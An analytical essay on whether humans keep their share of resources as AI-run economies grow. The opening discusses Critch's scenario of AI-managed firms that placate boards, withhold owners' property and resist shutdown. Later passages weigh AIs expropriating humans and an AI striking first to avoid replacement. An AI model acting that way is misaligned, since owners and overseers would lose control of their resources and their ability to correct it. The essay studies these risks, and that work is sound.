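Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has imagined how human owners might lose control of their companies. In his story, companies buy AI management assistants, which do so well that boards let them run more and more of the business. The most automated companies make deals faster and begin trading mainly with each other, in materials, property, construction and utilities. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. The boards gradually become unsure whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down, and they go on using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

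Christiano asked why any of these firms would behave this way if its AI manager were aligned with the shareholders. An aligned firm would also automate, invest heavily and trade with the other firms, so these behaviors don't distinguish the good case from the bad one. The difference must come when the firm could pay out resources but doesn't. He asked what an aligned manager would decide at that point, and why it wouldn't explain the danger to the board. If food and water were running short, he would expect such a manager to work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

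Critch argues that competition can push company boards to stop correcting their AI managers. At first, a board meets its AI manager regularly to correct it, but the meetings slow the company down. The board tells the manager to stop holding them, even after the manager warns that it will then serve the board less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree to do so. Critch also objects to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, because even a system that is 99.99% right can go wrong as small errors compound; 0.9999 multiplied by itself ten thousand times is about 0.37.

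Christiano replied that a manager who keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment, as is one who takes an owner's property and doesn't return it on request. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries over far less than the threat of extinction. He argued that governments would hear about the danger in time if their own AI advisers were honest, and that the leading powers are few enough to bargain with one another. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, ending in extinction this century, at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3%.

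Christiano seems right that a machine that really serves its shareholders will pay them when they ask, and that competition alone doesn't give it a reason to refuse. But he also expects many customers to be satisfied with systems that please the board and pass the best audits people can understand, so commercial pressure may not produce anything safer. He and Critch largely agree on that point. Boards would then believe they owned obedient companies and would find out otherwise only when they tried to withdraw a lot of money. One precaution would be to make large withdrawals regularly from the start, while the courts could still compel payment.

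A firm can also harm its owners without keeping anything from them. As another participant observed, a company may raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live. A delegate that considers only a portfolio's value could do similar harm on a much larger scale.

### Why AIs might respect human property

Even if many AIs don't care about their owners at all, they could still have selfish reasons to leave human property alone, argues Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI. He expects AIs to be much better than people at earning money, so most of them can get rich lawfully, and they will want the law to protect their wealth from other AIs. Every generation of AIs can also expect newer ones to make it obsolete. Working people leave the savings of everyone over 80 alone partly because they would worry about who was next, and an ageing AI would have the same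 worry.

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett illustrates a peaceful transition with another writer's comparison of humanity to something like a landed aristocracy living off a highly productive population of AIs. The comparison isn't entirely comforting, since landed aristocracies lost most of their dominance after the industrial revolution.

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops Barnett's kind of argument in the most detail. He asks why the other 49 US states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska, given that they could change the constitution and would win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop working and investing. His historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik programme of confiscation between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by about 80%, the grain harvest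 by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by nearly 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so confiscation can't have caused all of the decline.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan questioned the argument in an interview on his podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). The Bolsheviks robbed people whose work the country needed, but Filan asked why AIs would hesitate to rob people who produce nothing. The AIs could take everything from those people and spare everyone who still does some work, and no working AI would have reason to worry.

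Assadi answered by imagining three types of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. Type A works now, but like humans it will one day be obsolete and want to live on its savings. If the rule is that obsolete owners lose their property, A will be next, and B and C may follow. Even a type that never expected to become obsolete might hold back from taking human property, because A and B, fearing for their own, could refuse to work for it at the old wages.

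Fear of setting a precedent can deter AIs from robbing humans who will never again be useful or dangerous, but this depends on how much the humans own. Suppose that humans hold a fraction *h* of all resources, and the AIs could seize it without using up any resources and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's holdings would then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If the precedent creates a probability *p* that an AI later loses everything, the AI gains on average only when (1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) is more than 1, or equivalently when *p* is smaller than *h*. A 2% risk of being the next victim is therefore enough to deter the AIs if humans hold 1% of resources, but the risk has to be above 90% if humans hold 90%.

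Barnett and Assadi both expect AIs to own most things eventually, and in that world their argument gives humans fairly good protection for what little they have left. It is a problem for the three-coalition scenario, where humans own almost everything. The fear of being expropriated next would protect them least in that case, and they would have to rely mainly on aligned delegates or their own power.

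Taking only part of the property is also safer than taking all of it. Assadi notes that conquerors have rarely seized everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. But his example of a sensible policy towards weaker owners is Thomas Jefferson's plan to teach Native Americans modern farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could acquire the rest. Assadi considers the plan economically rational but does not call it just. Owners who lost 90% of their holdings might survive and even be comfortable, but the original division of resources would be gone.

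Filan also worried that one successful theft could make the next more tempting, setting off a chain reaction. If each of 100 independent AIs has a 0.5% chance of trying to take some human property, the chance that at least one tries is about 39%. With 500 AIs, it is about 92%. Assadi replied that other AIs might police the thieves, since everyone's property would be at stake. That is plausible, but nobody stopped Andrew Jackson's government when it broke Jefferson's arrangements with the Cherokee because settlers wanted the land.

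The AIs might instead agree to rob only humans. Assadi doubts that a division between AIs and humans would seem natural in a world full of mixed organisations, and he expects AIs to have trouble trusting each other's promises. He accepts that nineteenth-century settlers seem to have gained by destroying the Tasmanians and taking everything, but he points out that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two groups had never shared a legal system. Humans and AIs would have shared one for a long time before the gap between them grew that wide.

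His argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows all the others, because that AI would have nobody to fear. It weakens if progress ends, or if AIs can upgrade themselves indefinitely and never become obsolete. He told AXRP that the chance of something like extinction or human slavery would be roughly 5% to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps double that if they didn't.

### AIs as members of the coalitions

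Assadi's argument requires AIs to have property they could lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* makes a similar proposal for a different reason. A company whose AI shares only 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI will want to avoid being replaced. Each side gains by striking first. A promise not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue for the breach.

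Trade could make peace possible between rival coalitions. In a made-up example, each side gets 3 if both are peaceful, 4 if it attacks a peaceful opponent, 0 if it is the victim, and 1 if both attack. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose AIs can make enforceable contracts, for example to exchange a cancer treatment for computing power. If many such deals add 5 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, peace is worth 8 and a surprise attack only 4. Peace still isn't guaranteed, because attacking remains the best response to someone who is about to attack. And if the gains from trade drop below 1, attacking is again better whatever the other side does.

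The outcome then depends on whether people still have something to sell. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that they might for a long time, even if AIs are better at every task, because AI labour could be so valuable that it would be profitable to leave some jobs to humans. A commenter on the paper objected that AIs may also cost less to sustain than humans, in which case people couldn't live on the wages they could get. That seems right about labour, since comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but doesn't guarantee that wages will cover the cost of living.

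Human owners can offer AIs more than their labour. *Give AIs a stake in the future* points out that humanity enters this period with all the computing power and capital. An AI company could try to build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people. That gives owners leverage at first, but it would fade as AIs saved their earnings and bought their own factories.

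Owners might grant these rights just to increase growth. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares AIs without rights to unfree labourers, who have little reason to invent anything because their owners keep the proceeds. But developers might be able to train AIs that like inventing things without being paid. Assadi himself thinks the first AIs will be easy to align and would hand most of their wages back to their creators. Filan replied that if developers can train AIs to do that, they can presumably train them to respect people without giving the AIs property. Assadi answered that later generations of AIs may drift away from what people want, and that humans should have a working property system in place by then.

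If AIs had property rights, some would become owners in the coalitions as well as delegates. Suppose the AIs in the coalition with 10% of all resources begin with nothing, save most of their wages, and end up owning eight of those ten percentage points. An outsider would see no change in the coalition's share, but its human members would have lost four-fifths of their share without any theft or broken contract.

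*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests the A-corp, a company that an AI runs and people own, as a compromise. It responds to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that AI will be a growing part of the economy anyway, and that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate. This argument relies on powers that Kulveit and colleagues expect to become hollow. *How to Count AIs* also concedes that human owners have little reason to let an A-corp spend money on the AI's private goals. An AI with such goals would therefore have much less to lose by rebelling than one that owned property.

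### People who start with nothing

A person whose only asset is the ability to work would begin with no share in this world. Family, charity or the state might support them, but no coalition would need them as a member.

The token tax in *Position* is one proposal for raising the money. AI companies measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are small pieces of text, so revenue from the tax would grow as AI replaced taxable workers. *Position* urges legislators to pass it before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. That timing makes sense because much seems to depend on the institutions a country already has when the money arrives. But a government would still have to decide to share the revenue with everyone, and a later government could reverse that decision. A country that taxes its AI companies heavily may also fear falling behind one that doesn't, and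 people in countries without AI companies would need a foreign government to pay them.

A small share of resources could be enough to keep people materially secure, even if they had almost no say over the rest. With the thousandfold growth in the three-coalition example, 1% of all resources, divided equally among a population of today's size, would give each person ten times the present average.

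It also matters whether people receive an income or a stake. A monthly payment gives the government power over its citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. A stake, such as shares in the AI companies registered in each person's name, gives people legal ownership and perhaps votes. But poor people might sell their shares early unless the law forbids it. A state that no longer needs its citizens could also cancel their shares as easily as their payments.

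In either case, people would have to secure their claim while they still had leverage. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how quickly that leverage is disappearing by tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money they spend unsupervised.

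## Do shares of resources stay fixed as the economy grows?

Even if everyone respects property rights, the 60/30/10 division could shift because one coalition might grow faster than the others. The third premise is that no coalition will grow much faster than the rest. The case for it starts from a model Christiano set out in 2014, which fits the past poorly but might fit a machine-run economy quite well.

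### Why shares might freeze

In Christiano's model, whoever controls resources also controls what they produce. Suppose the three coalitions own 60, 30 and 10 robot factories and use them only to build more factories. If each factory builds one copy of itself, the coalitions end up with 120, 60 and 20, so their shares stay the same. If one coalition instead used half its factories to make furniture every year, its share would dwindle. The most patient owners, who reinvest the most, would eventually own nearly everything, and shares would then hold steady as long as those owners stayed patient.

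Shares of resources have been far from fixed in the past, mostly because of people. An owner with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, since most output goes to workers as wages. Governments tax the owner's income, and heirs and later generations have their own aims.

Machine labour might remove each of these obstacles. Someone with 1% of the capital would also own about 1% of the machine workers, and so earn about 1% of the income from labour. The owner could also choose the machines' aims, including those of the machine that manages the estate. Christiano's answer on taxes is less convincing. He suggests that machines might win political representation, in which case an owner whose values were shared by 1% of the machines would have no particular reason to fear redistribution. But giving machines the vote would hand power to whoever built the most of them,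 so voters who owned few machines would have strong reason to refuse.

He also considers random losses. If accidents destroy 1% of everything each year, the world grows at 1% instead of 2% and the shares don't change. If one owner's loss is instead a lucky stranger's gain, strangers can expect to gain on average. But in an automated economy the "strangers" are machines, which owners can buy in proportion to their wealth. So luck needn't favour anyone on average, though it can still change actual shares substantially.

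### Hammers, hands and robots

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Stanford economist Philip Trammell and AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion using standard economics. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, its return falls and wages rise. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found robust evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

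Robots that can do all the work would end this self-correction, because an extra robot doesn't need an extra worker. Capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%. If everyone also faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, inequality would settle at an extreme level. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets all the income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

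In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital would ever take all the income. He points out that people keep investing only while the return covers depreciation plus whatever they need to make waiting worthwhile, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year. Fast progress makes depreciation large, because next year's chip makes this year's nearly worthless. If cutting-edge AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, investment has to return at least 33%, and capital's share can reach 100% only if returns stay that high forever, however much capital accumulates. Otherwise capital's share might stop rising at 70% or 80% of income.

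If Albrecht is right, people will keep earning a fifth or more of all income from their work, including people who own no capital, and Christiano's freeze is only partial. But a factory that copies itself once a year returns 100% a year, well above the 33% threshold. Returns would have to fall eventually if production needs land or energy that nobody can make more of, though that might not happen for a very long time. Albrecht's objection seems to apply more to the decades of transition than to the world after it.

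The blogger Zvi makes almost the opposite complaint in *Dos Capital*. He thinks the conclusion follows so easily from its assumptions that it is "basic math", but he objects to the assumptions that humans will still own the capital, control their decisions and have property rights that hold on the scale of galaxies. These objections concern the first two premises. If either failed, steady shares would not help human owners.

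### What small differences in growth do

Christiano's freeze needs equal growth rates. Let *s* be a coalition's starting share and *g* its yearly growth rate. After *t* years:

new share = *s*(1 + *g*)^*t* ÷ (the sum of *s*(1 + *g*)^*t* for all the coalitions)

If every coalition has the same *g*, the growth terms cancel and the shares stay fixed. But if the 30% coalition grows at 10% a year and the other two grow at 9%, the ratio of its resources to theirs increases by a factor of (1.10/1.09)^100, or about 2.5, over a century. That ratio goes from 30:70 to about 75:70, which gives the fast coalition about 52% of all resources, the former leader 41%, and the smallest coalition 7%. After two centuries, the fast coalition has 73%.

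Suppose a coalition starts with 30% of resources and doubles its holdings one more time than the rest before growth ends. Its 30 becomes 60 against 70, which raises its share to 46%. Three extra doublings would raise it to 77%. The result is the same whether the doublings take a century or a few months, so very fast growth could change shares long before anybody had negotiated a treaty about them.

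The scenario still works if the coalitions' shares of resources drift from 60/30/10 to 50/35/15, but it fails if one coalition reaches 99%. The outcome therefore depends on how much their growth rates differ, and for how long.

### Saving, patience and taxes

Suppose an owner with 1% of all resources invests everything, while the owners of the other 99% use up nine tenths of theirs and invest the rest. For every 1 unit the first owner invests, the others invest 9.9. The first owner therefore gets 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the resources that grow from these investments, so patience alone has multiplied their long-run influence by about nine.

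A steady difference in saving changes shares even more. If everyone earns 10% a year, but the patient owner reinvests all of it and the others reinvest half, the patient owner's wealth grows at 10% a year and the others' at 5%. After a century, the patient owner's share has risen from 1% to 51%.

A pension fund whose trustees want to protect a rainforest will have less influence later if it spends money on pensions and trees now, because it can't use that money to buy power stations. Trammell and Patel note that US foundations have to spend about 5% of their assets each year, and say this minimum would hardly matter if returns were many times higher. A foundation would still get richer, but if returns were 100% a year for thirty years, one that spent 5% of its assets annually would end up with about a fifth as much as one that spent nothing, because 0.95^30 is about 0.21.

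Patience also has to last across generations. Family fortunes have usually ended when an heir squandered them, and in an automated world that heir could never earn the money back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect owners to bind themselves and their successors through trusts that heirs can't spend quickly, and perhaps through AI agents, which may be easier to commit to a policy than people are. A coalition whose citizens can vote to spend the surplus would find it harder to bind itself than one run by a family or a committee, and so might lose share to it.

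Taxes on savers would push the other way. Trammell and Patel propose a steep global tax on capital, and consider forcing rich individuals to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. It would be difficult to make the tax global, because high returns let investors build up capital abroad quickly. With returns of 5% a year, an investor who sends all new investment abroad needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there as at home; at 100% a year, one year is enough. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that wouldn't report American customers. Switzerland was too small to resist, but a tax haven full of self-copying factories might soon be larger than the countries trying to punish it.

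A tax can therefore even out shares inside a coalition while reducing that coalition's share relative to the others. Suppose everyone earns a 10% return, and two of three coalitions tax away a tenth of it to pay for public services. Those two grow at 9% a year while the third grows at 10%, and the third coalition's share of resources rises from 30% to 52% in a century. The taxing coalitions lose less if poor citizens reinvest what they receive. Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax would lead savers to invest less, and that workers would then pay for it through lower wages, as long as labour still matters.

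### Risk, luck and owning a bit of everything

Two owners who save equally can still end up with different shares of resources because they take different risks. An owner might, for example, be able to bet any fraction of its wealth repeatedly, at even odds, on something that succeeds 60% of the time. Betting everything gives the highest average wealth, but the first failure wipes the owner out. Betting half each time typically loses about 3% a round, because a win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Betting a fifth, the fraction given by the Kelly rule for maximizing long-run growth, typically gains about 2% a round.

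Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. Trustees who tell their AI delegate to keep the members safe may be asking it to bet less than a fifth, in which case their share will slowly shrink. Ambitious owners who bet more than a fifth will mostly go bust.

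Luck also makes the shares of owners who follow the same rule diverge. If two owners start equally rich and their growth rates vary independently by about five percentage points a year around the same average, one could easily be twice as rich as the other after a century.

Owners can protect themselves against most of this by buying a bit of everything. If each coalition held its wealth in a fund that owned the whole world's industry, differences in growth between industries would not change anyone's share. Holding only part of their wealth this way would also help. In the example where the 30% coalition's industry grows at 10% and the rest at 9%, suppose each coalition had put half its wealth into the fund at the start and left it there. The fast coalition would then hold about 41% after a century, instead of 52%, because the others would own part of its industry.

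But such a fund might miss the most important assets. Much growth comes from small new firms that take business from old ones, and outsiders usually can't buy into them while they are growing fastest. In the United States, privately held firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay thinks new technologies will keep creating kinds of capital that outsiders can't value, and that AIs will have better information.

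Rival coalitions also face a political obstacle to investing in each other's industry. If the 10% coalition buys factories in the 60% coalition's territory, their safety depends on the larger coalition. And a coalition trying to outgrow the others would be foolish to sell them part of its industry.

### Companies with no upper limit on size

*Ascended Economy?* suggested in 2016 that automated funds might beat Wall Street partly because they would have no managers taking a cut of the money. A more recent essay, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, imagines that everyone with money tells the same powerful AI to earn the highest possible return. The best markets, such as advanced chip-making, need enormous capital and years of know-how, and the first firms to enter them set prices just low enough to keep newcomers out. The fastest-growing firm puts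 its profits into the next-best market, then the next, and can keep expanding because its AI manager can copy itself as often as needed. It ends up owning everything worth owning, and most of it belongs to people whose agents happened to pick good ideas in the first few minutes.

The essay explains why a giant AI-run firm might not suffer from its size, but not quite why it would grow faster than a small one. If a dollar earns the same return in both, they grow at the same rate, and the giant's share of the economy stays the same. To grow faster, the giant would need some advantage that increases with size.

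Trammell and Patel give one reason that shares might shift toward larger owners. Good investment advice and research cost about the same whether an owner has a million dollars or a billion, so large owners can afford better. The largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. AI could make advice much cheaper, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this would close the gap in returns entirely. The gap is a serious problem for individual savers, but it seems less serious for coalitions, because a coalition with even a tenth of the world's resources may be able to afford almost any advice or research.

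A single giant company could also have several owners. Rival coalitions might not choose to merge, but if they put all their industry into one firm and took 60%, 30% and 10% of its shares, their holdings would be as steady as those in Christiano's model. Trammell and Patel say that where large investors earn more, people would want to hand their capital to a few of them for a proportional share of the profit, if doing so cost nothing. But in the merged firm, the 60% shareholder could outvote the other two. A reader commenting on the conglomerate essay warns that small shareholders would eventually lose everything through laws written for the large ones, monopoly prices or force, and compares them to the Chinese during the Opium Wars.

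### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries might have the advantage of size that the conglomerate essay needs. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers what happens if growth gets faster as an economy gets larger. At present a larger economy can't simply buy more people. Once AI and robots do all the work, extra output can pay for extra workers, who produce more output, which pays for more workers. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. If it did, though, the output of a self-contained economy might follow the equation

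*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Under this formula, three coalitions that don't trade, with outputs of 60, 30 and 10 and *k* set at 0.001, start out growing at 6%, 3% and 1% a year. Their shares of total output are about 74%, 21% and 5% after ten years, and 90%, 8% and 2% after fifteen. The formula gives the largest coalition infinite output in the seventeenth year, so its growth must slow before then, but by that time the other two coalitions' shares would be negligible.

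Two economies that trade freely grow like one larger economy. In the 60/30/10 example, if the 30% and 10% coalitions combine, they start as a bloc with 40% of output and still have 14% after fifteen years, compared with 10% if they stay apart. Their share still falls because the leader's economy is larger than their combined one. With shares of 40/30/30, the two smaller coalitions could trade with each other, shut out the leader and outgrow it. According to Davidson, a coalition therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, as the leader has in the 60/30/10 example.

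The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and together with its allies it produces more than half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a comparable rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

The leader would lose output if it cut off trade, because no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself. The supply chain runs through companies like the Dutch machine-maker ASML. In Davidson's illustration, a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third, which still leaves the leader with more than half of the total. If economies were doubling every few weeks, the leader would soon make up the loss. It could also threaten to cut off trade unless it got terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

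Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training techniques. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart. And most of the world's factories are outside the country that leads in AI, so its AI companies would earn a lot by helping, say, German factories build better robots. To stop this, the leader's government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. A group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, as might a US-led alliance competing with authoritarian states.

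A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to become much easier to keep once AIs do the research, because no human scientist will know enough to leak anything and no human spy can join a company staffed only by AIs. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could then outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. That sounds right for knowledge that stays in a data centre, but rivals can still buy the country's products and study them.

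Copying the leader's technology probably wouldn't make the coalitions equal, either. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because they had plenty of workers whom imported machines could make more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when machines no longer need workers. A country with a tenth of the leader's capital and all of its technology would then grow as fast as the leader and stay a tenth of its size. This is probably the best argument for the third premise, but it holds only if the leader fails to keep its technology to itself.

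The members of a leading bloc might also hesitate because some of them could be outgrown next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal resources, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against anyone outgrowing anyone else. But a shared ideology could hold the 51 together, as could a government strong enough to stop any part of its economy from breaking away. The 60% coalition in the example consists mainly of one state, so it would have little reason to fear such a split.

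Davidson considers whether a single company could overtake the rest of the world, supposing that it has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machinery. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so if the monopoly lasts nine more months, the company's machinery would have to double every month to overtake everyone else, reaching $512 trillion. He originally thought this unlikely because he expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI could do all human work. He later judged it more plausible after considering AI systems that had already rapidly improved their own software. The company would still need its government not to intervene.

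### Taking the solar system first

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of the solar system's resources are still unowned. A coalition that took most of them would have beaten its rivals, however small its share of the economy on Earth.

Davidson points out that if a coalition with 60% of the economy can claim only 60% of space, the shares don't change. Its share grows only if arriving early lets it shut others out, and he isn't sure that it would. But he adds that even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country's better technology has given it 90% of world output. If growth were confined to Earth, that country would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up. If it claims 90% of the solar system before that happens, the others can no longer catch up.

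*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a small head start could be decisive. It considers a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the sun. The panels would power asteroid mining, which would supply material for more panels. In an earlier study it builds on, 99% of the material comes in the last 4 years of a 31-year project, so the outcome depends almost entirely on who reaches those years first. In the paper's own example, the first mover has about five times as much energy as its rival near the end. Four years after the first panels start work, a newcomer would need to launch about 80 times as many to catch up, which would mean spending $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million.

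One commenter on the essay objected that no power with the right technology would wait even a year, since that would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. The essay replies that a weaker power might turn to space while the leaders were still competing on Earth, and might pass its project off as asteroid mining. It gives only a 20% chance that anyone could hide a project this way, and then only briefly. Another commenter noted that the machinery for self-copying factories in space barely exists, and that developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret. Growth on Earth might also settle the contest before anyone has built much in space.

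If one of two otherwise equal rivals had a fivefold lead, they would split resources about 83% to 17%, which still leaves two owners. To become the single winner, the leader would have to use its energy against its rival or build panels closer to the sun that shade the rival's. But the coalitions may not start out equal. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

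Present law would do little to slow such a race. According to The Space Review, Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars nations from claiming Earth orbit through use or occupation, and the same rule applies to the rest of outer space. But American law already lets companies mine asteroids, and *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers it entirely legal to surround the sun with panels. A coalition could therefore collect most of the sun's light without claiming territory or violating the treaty.

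### When growth runs out

Differences in growth rates can change shares only while there is growth. An economy that went from using the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using all of the sun's light would grow about a billionfold, or roughly thirty doublings. Suppose a coalition starts with 30% of resources and grows at 10% a year while the others grow at 9%. By the time it has doubled thirty times, the others will have doubled about twenty-seven times, and it will hold about 76% of the total. If the others grew at 9.9%, it would hold about 34%. So the original division survives thirty doublings fairly well if growth rates match to within about one part in a hundred, but not if they differ by one part in ten.

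Free exchange of technology might keep the coalitions' growth rates close, but differences in saving could easily push them apart. A coalition that spends a tenth of its yearly return on its citizens grows a tenth more slowly than one that earns the same return and reinvests all of it.

Near the limits of technology, owners can no longer increase their share by saving more or inventing something first, because what they produce depends on how much energy and matter they hold. Natural resources now earn only about 5% of the world's income. Trammell and Patel presume that this share would rise to 100% if machines and solar panels filled the available space. The 10% coalition's mines would then be worth much more than they were during the boom, but they would be a tiny part of the total, since nearly all energy and matter is off the Earth.

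The final division would therefore depend mostly on who gets which part of space, and the coalitions could settle that before they had finished growing. If the smallest coalition secured an enforceable right to 10% of the sun's light early on, it would end up with about 10% of everything, even if its share of the Earth's economy had fallen to 2%.

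## Can a majority copy whatever a rival does to gain influence?

The coalitions' growth rates would stay close together if each could copy whatever the fastest-growing one was doing. For example, if one coalition found that factories on the Moon were more profitable than factories in the desert, the others would start building on the Moon too. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano generalized this idea into the premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it.

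The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then win with the same strategy, because an extra mark never hurts.

### A game in which copying works

The argument builds on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit Sum Games*. In her game, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a prize. No share can be negative and the shares add up to one, so players can't create or destroy any of the prize. The division may depend on a fact that no player knows, such as whether mining asteroids will pay better than mining the sea bed. The game is also symmetric, which means that shares depend on what players do and not on who they are. If two players swapped actions, they would swap shares, and everyone else's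 share would stay the same.

Suppose a hundred players each control 1% of the world's resources. One is an unaligned AI and the other 99 are groups of humans. The humans can secure 99% of the prize, on average, in four steps.

1. They find out how the AI chooses its action. It might choose at random, with a 70% chance of mining asteroids and a 30% chance of mining the sea bed.
2. Each group chooses its own action by the same method, rolling its own dice.
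3. All hundred players now behave alike and the game treats them alike, so each can expect the same part of the prize. This is true whichever kind of mining turns out to pay.
4. The hundred equal parts add up to one, so the AI can expect 1% and the humans 99%.

The humans can copy the AI's plan without knowing whether it is any good. If putting 70% into asteroids is a mistake, both sides make it, so the humans don't fall behind.

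Taylor proves that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize if it knows how the others choose their actions. Setting *k* to 100 gives the 99% in the example. But a coalition with 60% of the players meets the threshold for *k* = 2 (half) and not for *k* = 3 (two thirds), so the theorem guarantees it only half of the prize. If the other 40% act together, the larger coalition can copy that bloc once, but its remaining 20% are too few to form a second copy.

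A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games, a coalition with almost two thirds of the players can't get more than half. In a simple example, five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour divide the prize. Two of them team up and choose different colours. If the other three all choose red, the pair's blue player wins everything. If the three split two and one, the less popular colour has one player from each team, and the teams get half each. So the three can't get more than half, even if they know in advance what the pair will do.

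A coalition with less than half of the players has no guarantee. Taylor shows this with a game in which everyone picks a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number divide the prize. A majority coalition can secretly draw a number and have all its members pick it. Each outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing right, and the outsiders together can expect at most 0.1% of the prize. The 30% and 10% coalitions could end up in that position even if they combined. Taylor doubts that a large coalition could keep such a secret, because small groups can spy on large ones more easily than the reverse. Her copying strategy doesn't need secrecy, since each copy only has to coordinate within itself.

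### From the game to the world

Christiano thinks the competition for long-run influence is roughly a game of this kind. Most of the resources available in the far future are in distant stars, which nothing we do now can change. Colonising space sooner would secure only slightly more of them, because our decisions would shift the start by decades and astronomical events take billions of years. He also expects groups with different values to stop wasting resources eventually, because any waste leaves room for a change that all of them would prefer. If the total is more or less fixed, our decisions mainly affect how it is divided, unless we cause our own extinction.

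Plans for gathering resources are the easiest to copy. If an unaligned AI makes money by running power stations, an aligned AI can do the same and pay the profits to its owner. Other plans depend on how many people share one's values, so a majority can copy a minority's plan but not the reverse. For example, the owners in the 10% coalition might lend money only to people who share their values. Owners in the 60% coalition could copy that policy if their own values were at least as common, but a small group that copied a large one would soon run out of borrowers.

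The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips can cover its territory with machines that make nothing else, but copying it exactly would leave people with only paperclips. They need machines that hold territory just as well but can do something different later, and these might take more resources to build. If each took 20% more, people with 99% of the resources could build only as many as 82.5% would otherwise have built, but they would still end up with 98.8% of the territory. A single disadvantage of this size hardly matters to such a large majority, though it would reduce a coalition's share from 60% to about 56%.

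Taylor warned that real players aren't interchangeable, because the best way to gain resources depends on a player's location. A landlocked coalition can't copy a rival that charges ships a toll to use a busy strait. It would have to copy a more general plan, such as charging for whatever its neighbours can't easily do without. Taylor didn't think it was obvious how to infer such a plan from a rival's behaviour.

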